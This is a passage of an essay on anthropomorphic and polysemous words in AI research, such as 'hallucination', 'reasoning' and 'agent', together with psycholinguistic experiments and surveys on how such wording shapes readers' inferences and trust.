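Wei and colleagues could answer a critic of their title by pointing to the sentence near the end of their paper. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) think such answers have become a habit in AI research. Most words are polysemous, which means they have several related meanings. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy "strategic" when speakers benefit from a word's ordinary meaning while keeping a narrow technical one to fall back on. They coin the word "glosslighting" for this, from "glossary" and "gaslighting".

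One of their examples is "introspection". Some researchers say that a model introspects if it can correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out, even with access to the first model's training data. Kadavath and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared two models' predictions. But the definition is easy to meet. An office printer can report that it is low on ink, and a better printer couldn't work this out from the first one's manual, yet nobody would say that the first printer had looked into itself. LaCroix and colleagues quote a paper that explains in a footnote that words like "thought" and "metacognition" imply no equivalence between models and humans. They don't think a footnote is enough, because many people will come across the words without seeing the footnote.

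"Hallucination" is another example. In 1982, computer scientists working on text used it for analyses that were completely wrong but that the system didn't flag as wrong. Others working on images used it for made-up details that could be useful. It now usually means a false statement by a language model, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. LaCroix and colleagues cite a headline reporting a claim that models hallucinate less than humans. The comparison makes sense if "hallucinate" means "confidently say something false". In the ordinary sense, most people hardly ever hallucinate, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a program to do so.

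They make a similar point about "agent", which in AI can mean little more than a program that repeatedly produces text, uses tools and processes the results. When Google says that its agents "pursue goals", readers may expect something that can be blamed. "Alignment" suggests harmony between a system and human values, though researchers often use a much narrower measure, such as which of two answers people prefer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that ordinary verbs can have this effect too. The sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" grammatically treats the program as a speaker who means something.

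This criticism complicates Wittgenstein's treatment of "unconscious toothache". He didn't object to the phrase because the dentists could say what they meant by it. According to LaCroix and colleagues, a speaker's ability to do this may be part of the problem, since he can fall back on his stated definition when challenged. Wittgenstein mostly had in mind people who confuse themselves and only need to be reminded of their own convention. A reminder won't help when a company already knows what it means by a word and sells more subscriptions because customers misunderstand it.

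We can still test such a claim by retranslating it and asking whether people would care about it as much in the other words. "Worked examples more than double a model's score on school mathematics" is an important result whatever we call it. "Our program can think" is more exciting than "Our program has a setting that makes it produce more text before its answer", though the longer sentence describes the setting called "enable thinking" that LaCroix and colleagues mention.

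Two parts of LaCroix and colleagues' argument are weaker. They say that until the 1990s psychological words for machines circulated mostly among experts who knew the words' limits. But newspapers had reported on "electronic brains" in 1946, and LaCroix and colleagues quote the *New York Times* on an early neural network that the US Navy expected to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". They also say that "strategic" polysemy needn't be intentional, since it is enough that speakers can foresee how others will understand them. Most readers will take "strategic" to imply a strategy, and "glosslighting" to imply something deliberate, like gaslighting. LaCroix and colleagues explain in a footnote that gaslighting need not be deliberate either, but by their own standard the footnote shouldn't be enough, because they can foresee how most readers will understand these words.

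### Borrowed words in other sciences

All sciences borrow words, as LaCroix and colleagues accept. In physics, a man who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work, since work is force multiplied by the distance something moves. Students may find this odd, but no one has concluded that he isn't working in the ordinary sense. McDermott ended his paper by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

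People decide whom to trust and whom to blame partly by asking who knew, understood or reasoned, so it matters what the public thinks these words mean, whereas little depends on what it thinks "work" means in physics. LaCroix and colleagues compare the psychological words with Darwinian terms such as "fitness" and "competition", which had a precise use in biology but which people used elsewhere to justify cruelty towards the poor and weak.

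Borrowed words can also lead researchers to look for things they would otherwise have missed. LaCroix and colleagues mention "reward", which computer scientists took from psychologists' work on how animals learn and used in designing learning programs. Neuroscientists then used the mathematics of these programs to explain the activity of cells that release dopamine. "Reasoning" may have helped in a similar way. The word gave researchers the idea of reading a model's text for mistakes and signs of misconduct, and they have found plenty of both. Google's figures could only have come from comparing what the model wrote with what it did.

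Kambhampati and colleagues answer that the word has also misled researchers. Some treated the length of the text as a measure of how hard a model was thinking. Searchformer's developers trained the program on records of a search method called A*, and said it had become "more optimal" than A* because its own records were shorter. But under standard conditions A* provably finds a best path, so no program can find a better one. The claim is reasonable if it means only that Searchformer writes down fewer steps. Someone who had called the records "output before the answer" would have been less likely to suggest that Searchformer finds better paths.

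A label can help researchers think of experiments and still be a poor way to report them. The chemists' use of "acid" worked for both because they had found out what the new acids shared with the old ones. Researchers have found that the text they call "reasoning" resembles human reasoning in its wording and in its usefulness for solving problems, but much less in how reliably it explains what produced the answer.

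### New words for machines

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose making up new words where the old ones cause trouble. They think people and machines sort things differently, so our words won't fit what a model does. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and there may be a general idea behind it that nobody has a word for. Other researchers have found patterns in a chess program's play that were new to human players, and taught some of these patterns to four leading grandmasters.

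Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would protect researchers from seeing what they want to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity rose and fell with how favourable a text was, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M after it, for "machine", as a reminder that what the unit responds to is probably not quite what we call sentiment.

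Researchers have also tried teaching new words to a language model by adding each word to its vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it. They could use one new word to control the length of the model's answers and another to control how varied the answers were. They defined a third from the model's own ratings of answers, so that people could use it in a request to see what sort of answer the model rates highly.

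Chen and colleagues begin their paper with Wittgenstein's sentence from the *Tractatus* that the limits of his language are the limits of his world. A passage in the *Blue Book* would have suited them better. He says there that ordinary language holds our minds in one position, and that we sometimes want a notation that stresses a difference more strongly or brings out a likeness. He also imagines someone who dislikes the boundaries of the English counties and says that the *real* Devonshire is somewhere else. Wittgenstein would tell him that he wants a new notation, which wouldn't change the geography. Some of the dispute over whether models "really" reason may also be about notation, though not the part that Chen and colleagues could settle by experiment.

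Wittgenstein usually wanted people to compare a new notation with the old one until they stopped being puzzled, and then they could go back to speaking as before. The scientist and the doubter no longer need the phrase "painless decay" once they see that they agree about the tooth. Hewitt and colleagues, however, want words that people will keep using. That seems reasonable for a chess pattern that players would otherwise need a paragraph to describe each time. Chess players already use "fork" and "pin" without being misled.

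But a new word alone doesn't keep out the old expectations. Anyone reading quickly will still take "sentiment" with a small M to mean sentiment, and if researchers chose a meaningless code instead, they would have to explain it, probably by comparing it to sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues also describe the project as communication between people and machines, and say that machines have their own "concepts" and "understand the world differently". They may be right, but they use several of the disputed words to explain why we need new ones. We could say more cautiously that a model responds in the same way to things that we would put in different groups.

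A new word also needs a use. The word for longer answers has one, because we can put it in a request and count the words in the reply. "Derivational trace" has a use too, and readers are less likely to mistake it for a confession. It hasn't caught on, perhaps because it is ugly, and most researchers now write "CoT" for "chain of thought". "CoT" might in time become as colourless as "GPS", which McDermott said in 1976 merely stood for a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles.

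But the same researchers ask whether the CoT is "faithful". We call a translation faithful if it matches the original, so the word suggests that the model has already reasoned in some other form, which the text copies well or badly. This supposed original is very like the second, silent text that Wittgenstein failed to find underneath "I should be delighted to see you". Chen and colleagues changed the question and checked whether the model mentioned what had changed its answer, rather than comparing the written reasoning with an original.

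## Experiments and surveys on what the words suggest

Wittgenstein's claim that similar forms of words tempt us to expect similar uses is partly a claim about people. He described puzzles and expected readers to recognise the temptation in themselves, rather than collecting evidence for it. But a reader who finds "unconscious toothache" clear can't tell from his own reaction whether he or Wittgenstein is unusual. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested some related claims, mostly on students and online respondents.

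### Inferences we make without noticing

Someone who hears that a secretary fell out of a window will probably assume, without being told, that the secretary was a woman, had been inside a building and got hurt. Fischer and Engelhardt (2019) explain in *Eyes as windows to minds* that speaking is slow and inferring is fast, so speakers leave out what their listeners will fill in. If the case is unusual, speakers generally say so, and listeners quickly drop the assumptions that don't fit.

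Fischer, a philosopher, and Engelhardt, a psychologist, studied how people understand words with one common sense and several rarer ones. In a random sample of British texts, "see" referred to eyesight in 68 per cent of cases and to knowledge or understanding, as in "I see your point", in 12 per cent. They suggest that we understand the rarer use by starting from the common one and suppressing whatever doesn't fit. With "I see your point", we keep the idea that the speaker knows what the point is, but suppress the idea that it is in front of them.

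One prediction is that when a word is used in a rarer sense, we will sometimes fail to suppress everything its usual sense wrongly suggests. This should happen when the usual sense is much more common than the others, when we rely on it to understand the rarer use, and when only some of what it suggests applies.

The hypothesis covers only part of what Wittgenstein had in mind. He was also concerned with different words that conjugate alike, such as "believe" and "beat", whereas Fischer and Engelhardt studied different uses of one word. And the hesitations they measured lasted about a second, much less than Augustine's puzzlement about time.

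### The problems Jack left behind

Two of their sentences differ only in the verb:

- Jack sees the problems he left behind.
- Jack is aware of the problems he left behind.

Both sentences can mean that Jack knows what problems he used to have. But what we see with our eyes is normally in front of us. If a listener infers from "sees" that the problems are in front of Jack, "behind" will clash with that inference. "Is aware of" has a weaker connection with eyesight, so the second sentence should cause less trouble. Neither "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" nor the same sentence with "is aware of" should cause any.

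Fischer and Engelhardt first checked whether students would accept the inference if someone spelled it out. The students were confident that "Josh sees the issues in play" doesn't imply that the issues are in front of him. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave this inference an average of 1.58, compared with 4.7 for the inference that a car is in front of a woman who sees it on the road.

In the first experiment, 38 students listened to 48 sentences of these kinds while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. After sentences like "Jack sees the problems he left behind", their pupils were significantly wider than during the second half of the sentence. After the versions with "is aware of", the increase was smaller and not significant. When the students then rated the sentences, on average they found the "aware" versions plausible and the "sees" versions neither plausible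 nor implausible.

In the second experiment, 36 students read similar sentences while a device tracked their eyes. After "Joe sees the problems that lie", they spent longer on "behind him" than on "ahead of him", as predicted. Their ratings closely matched those in the first experiment. But Fischer and Engelhardt had also predicted that readers would spend longer on "behind him" after "sees" than after "is aware of", and the readers didn't. The evidence for a difference between the two verbs therefore comes mainly from the ratings. The researchers concluded, as they had begun to suspect after the first experiment, that people also start from eyesight when they interpret "is aware of", but suppress the unwanted inference more successfully.

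The effect also depended on the rest of the sentence. Readers found it plausible that Joe sees the problems he has overcome, but implausible that he is aware of the problems that lie behind him. According to Fischer and Engelhardt, readers find it harder to stop thinking of a problem behind Joe as something he could look at, because it is still near him, while a problem he has overcome is gone.

Readers accepted the sentence "Joe sees the problems he has overcome." This supports the researchers' account over a possible simpler explanation, that when we say somebody sees a problem, we usually mean one he has to deal with now. If that were the reason, this sentence should have sounded just as odd. However, only two of the sentences used each phrase.

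They conclude that people make such inferences even when they know the inferences are wrong. But the students who rejected the inference about Josh and those who heard about Jack were different groups from the same population. The experiments therefore show that one group can reject an inference while a similar group is influenced by it, which is slightly weaker than showing that one person does both.

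Fischer and Engelhardt use their results to explain an argument about Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer wrote that in one sense Macbeth did see a dagger, since this is a natural way to describe his experience. The dagger wasn't real, so Ayer concluded that if Macbeth saw anything, it was something only he could see, which Ayer called a "sense-datum". But in this sense, "Macbeth saw a dagger" means only that his experience was like seeing one, which doesn't imply that he saw anything. Philosophers made a similar inference when they asked what we expect when we wait for someone who never comes, and answered that we expect a shadow of the fact.

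This use of "see" made up only about 1 per cent of the sample. The experiments with Jack and Joe tested whether people place a known problem in front of the person who knows it, not whether they think a hallucinated dagger must exist in some form. The same tendency may well explain both, but the experiments don't show that it does.

### Hannah's dress and a critic's objection

In another study, Fischer and other colleagues asked people to compare two short texts. One was "The hill seemed quite steep. The rambler thought it was gentle", and the other had "was" in place of "seemed". Speakers of English, German and Japanese tended to find the version with "was" more plausible. The researchers thought that "seemed" led readers to infer that the rambler believed the hill was steep, which the next sentence contradicts.

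Justin Sytsma, a philosopher in New Zealand, suggested instead that readers might take the hill to have seemed steep to the *writer*. There would then be no contradiction, and they might prefer "was" because steepness is more a matter of fact than of opinion. *Response to Sytsma and Roberts Allen Schmidtke* (2019) defends the original hypothesis as an explanation of why philosophers, though competent speakers, would make inferences that the context rules out. The two sides then decided to test the matter together.

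The first three experiments in *Inappropriate stereotypical inferences?* (Fischer, Engelhardt and Sytsma, 2020) favoured Sytsma's view. In the first, 106 people read versions that said outright that the hill seemed steep to the rambler, and found them rather contradictory. That would give readers of the original a reason to look for another interpretation. In the second, 44 people answered questions such as who the hill seemed steep to, and about 83 per cent of their answers chose the author. In the third, 43 people judged claims about visible things, such as hills, to be more objective than claims about matters such as whether a plan was good.

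In the main experiment, 48 students read pairs of sentences such as "The dress seemed blue. Hannah thought it was green" while a device tracked their eyes. In other versions, the dress "was", "looked" or "appeared" blue, or Hannah thought it was navy, which doesn't conflict with blue. When the colours conflicted, the students spent longer rereading "seemed blue" or "appeared blue" than "was blue", and rated the "seemed" and "appeared" versions less plausible. "Looked" didn't differ significantly from "was" on either measure. When Hannah thought the dress was navy, the verb didn't affect the ratings.

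The effect on the ratings was small. The verb was expected to matter more when the colours conflicted than when they didn't, but the overall test of this fell just short of significance (p = 0.076).

To test Sytsma's explanation, the researchers had 107 other people rate how subjective each claim was. If "The dress seemed blue" gives the writer's opinion, then the more subjective the claim is, the more plausible it should be that Hannah disagrees. Instead, the conflicting versions became less plausible as the claims became more subjective, whichever verb they contained. Fischer and colleagues, now including Sytsma, concluded that readers had taken the dress to seem blue to Hannah after all. This evidence is rather indirect, and most people had given the opposite answer when asked directly. The researchers reply that the question had suggested the other interpretation.

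Fischer and colleagues apply the result to another old argument for sense-data. When we look at a round coin from the side, it appears elliptical. Bertrand Russell and others concluded that we are directly aware of something elliptical, rather than of the round coin. Fischer and colleagues suggest that "appears" makes people infer that the viewer *thinks* the coin is elliptical. Someone who thought so wouldn't know that there was a round coin in front of her, and it would be natural to say she wasn't aware of one. But nobody who looks at a coin from the side thinks it is elliptical.

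The experiments make it credible that "appears" and "seems" suggest a belief even when the context rules it out. They don't show that this suggestion persuaded Russell, who had much longer to think about the coin than the students had for Hannah's dress. Fischer and colleagues reply that in other experiments, more reflection did not change people's judgments about philosophical examples. They suspect that reflection serves more to justify people's first reactions than to correct them.

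Later eye-tracking experiments found that such inferences could occur even when words before the verb had ruled them out. *The role of context on the suppression of belief inferences from appearance verbs* (2026) describes three more experiments, designed partly to find out why context helps some people more than others.

None of these sentences is about a machine, but the same method could test sentences that are. Researchers could show readers "The program remembers the address, but has no record of ever receiving it", and the same sentence with "contains" instead of "remembers". If readers hesitated more over the version with "remembers", they probably expected the program to recall an occasion. The hypothesis predicts that an engineer who reads about computer memory all day would hesitate less than her customers, because she may meet the computing sense of the word more often than the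 ordinary one and so have less need to suppress the ordinary one.

### Could a machine, a computer or a robot think?

In *Empirical Investigations*, Livengood and Sytsma describe asking 65 people online Wittgenstein's question, "Could a machine think?", before ChatGPT appeared. Of these, 17 (26 per cent) said yes. Of 75 others asked the same question about a computer, 27 (36 per cent) said yes, as did 27 of the 56 people (48 per cent) asked about a robot. The difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant, but the answers for "computer" didn't differ significantly from those for either.

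All but two of the 140 people in the first two groups said that computers are machines, and everyone in the third said that robots are. If robots are machines and a robot could think, then a machine could think. Each person answered only one version of the question, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were otherwise alike, perhaps one person in five would have said no about a machine and yes about a robot.

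Livengood and Sytsma suggest that when we discuss intelligence, we now talk more about computers and robots than about machines. This supports Trächtler's suggestion that some of the unease about thinking machines comes from the word "machine".

When explaining their answers, some participants wrote that a machine can't think because it has no brain, while others thought a computer could think because it does have one. Some mentioned feelings, free will or being alive. One had seen so many seemingly impossible things happen that they thought this might happen too. So some people took the question to be about what "think" and "machine" mean, and others took it to be about what engineers might achieve.

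Age made almost no difference to the answers about machines, though one might expect older participants to say yes less often, given Turing's prediction that by the year 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. Religion made a large difference. Of the 36 participants who took little or no part in organised religion, 15 said that a machine could think, compared with 2 of the other 29. People with some college education said yes more often than the rest, but the numbers are so small that this could easily be chance.

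Livengood and Sytsma don't think such a poll answers Wittgenstein's question. Someone who says no may be relying on what they mean by "think", or may have generalised from the washing machines and lawnmowers they know, as Turing thought people did. To find out which, Livengood and Sytsma would vary the question, measure how quickly people answer and study how people use the words in ordinary texts.

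They add that even a complete account of the words "think" and "machine" might not settle whether machines think. If people used "think" only for things with souls, and "machine" only for things without them, it would follow that no machine thinks. But if they used "think" for anything that could draw conclusions and change its plans when they failed, someone would have to build a machine to see whether it could.

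Livengood and Sytsma disagree with Wittgenstein's statement that philosophical problems are not empirical. But they agree with his advice, "don't think, but look!", and believe that looking carefully now requires the methods of the social sciences. Wittgenstein could hardly object to researchers checking his claims about ordinary usage, as long as they look at more than people's answers to the puzzling question itself.

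Newer surveys have asked about particular systems. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. About two thirds chose a number above 1, and people who used ChatGPT more tended to choose higher numbers. Someone who chose 5 may have meant only that she couldn't rule it out, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious.

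### Mental verbs in the news

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, studied how often news writers use psychological words for machines. They searched a collection of more than 20 billion words of online news in English for "mental verbs", such as "learns", "means" and "knows", with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject. According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms.

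The verb most often paired with "AI" was "needs", with over 600 occurrences, and the verb most often paired with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with only about 30. Both counts are tiny for so large a collection. Many of the examples also don't attribute a mind to anything. "AI needs a lot of data" is like "The car needs petrol", and "AI needs to be regulated" is about what governments should do. Even "learns" did not always imply that the technology was like a person. Mackiewicz and Aune had to read the sentences in context to find this out, because counting the verbs would not have shown it.

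*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) seems to contradict this result. It reports that 88 per cent of news articles about AI, and 74 per cent of paper abstracts at a leading language technology conference, contained anthropomorphic descriptions, which treat the technology as if it were human.

But the two studies counted different things. If each sentence in a 30-sentence article has a 7 per cent chance of containing such a description, about 89 per cent of such articles will contain at least one. The second study also counted more kinds of expression. A search for verbs after "AI" and "ChatGPT" misses "the chatbot thinks", as well as nouns such as "memory" and "hallucination".

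For the second study, the researchers also trained a program to rate abstracts, and found that such language had increased over time in every conference and journal they examined. This may be partly because the systems being described have changed. The phrase "answers questions" in a 2025 abstract may describe something that no system did in 1985.

We can't tell from either study whether the words misled anyone. An article with no mental verbs could still convince readers that a chatbot loves them, and a reader of "ChatGPT knows the capital of France" may expect only the right answer.

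### Changing only the description

Researchers can test how a description affects people by randomly assigning them to groups and giving each group a different description of the same system. If the groups' answers then differ, the difference is probably due to the description.

In Sytsma's earlier work on robots, people were generally unwilling to say that a simple robot with hard, metallic parts felt pain, but became mildly willing if its "hands" were soft and fleshy. They readily said that a simple robot could see. These responses fit Wittgenstein's remarks on the stone and the fly quite well. But softer hands are a difference in the robot itself, so people who responded to them weren't necessarily misled by words.

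In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, reported in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues described systems that make decisions about people and varied only the name, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The name affected how complex people thought the system was and some of their other judgments about it, including how much they trusted it.

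In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and some in technical ones, and asked which products they would trust. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in human terms. The kind of product mattered more, and human terms seemed to increase trust in some products but not in others.

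*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that our descriptions of AI systems influence how people understand them and what we allow them to do. Inie and colleagues' results don't refute this, but they count against the view that a psychological word always makes people trust a machine more. Their results also concern what people say about products they have never used, and someone who says she doesn't trust a chatbot may still follow its advice about her tax return.

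Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 people rate a language model's mental abilities and then make decisions, which they could change after seeing the model's advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who credited it with more feelings and experiences took it less often. So people who say that a chatbot "has a mind" may rely on it either more or less than average. The experiment didn't vary how the model was described, so we can't conclude that calling a model "intelligent" would make people follow its advice.

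Psychological words may have less influence on whether people attribute minds to machines than Wittgenstein's warning suggests. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of triangles and a circle moving about. The film contained no psychological words, yet most people described a chase, a fight and an escape. If a chatbot's fluent replies affect people in a similar way, renaming its "reasoning" will not stop them from thinking that it reasons. An experiment could compare the effects of wording and behaviour by varying both for the same system.

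### Why a survey can't settle what a word means

In one of their smaller studies, Fischer and colleagues asked 51 people how confident they were that various sentences could be accepted as saying something true. One was "When you look at a round coin sideways, the coin looks round". This is true in one familiar sense of "looks", since anyone who looks at the coin will judge it to be round. Although the instructions asked people to consider every sense of the verb they knew, they gave such sentences an average of only about 3 out of 7. The researchers concluded that people had probably judged whether the sentence was a natural thing to say rather than whether it could be true.

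The same problem had arisen with "plausible", which some readers may have understood as "likely to be true" and others as "appropriate to say". To interpret an answer, researchers have to know what people meant by the words in the question. They can run another survey, but then they have to know what people meant by the words in that one. In practice they stop when they understand the answers as one speaker understands another, which depends on how people ordinarily use the words.

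A majority can also be wrong about how it uses a word. Livengood and Sytsma point out that a person may use "machine" and "think" in ways that allow machines to think, and still say confidently that machines can't. We would notice the mismatch by comparing what she tells the researcher with what she says when she is busy with something else.

Suppose a dentist found that nine out of ten patients who read "You have unconscious toothache" asked for a painkiller. She would have good reason to write "You have a decayed tooth that doesn't hurt" instead. But the survey wouldn't show that the patients were in pain, or that she had misused the phrase, because she and her colleagues had agreed on what it meant.
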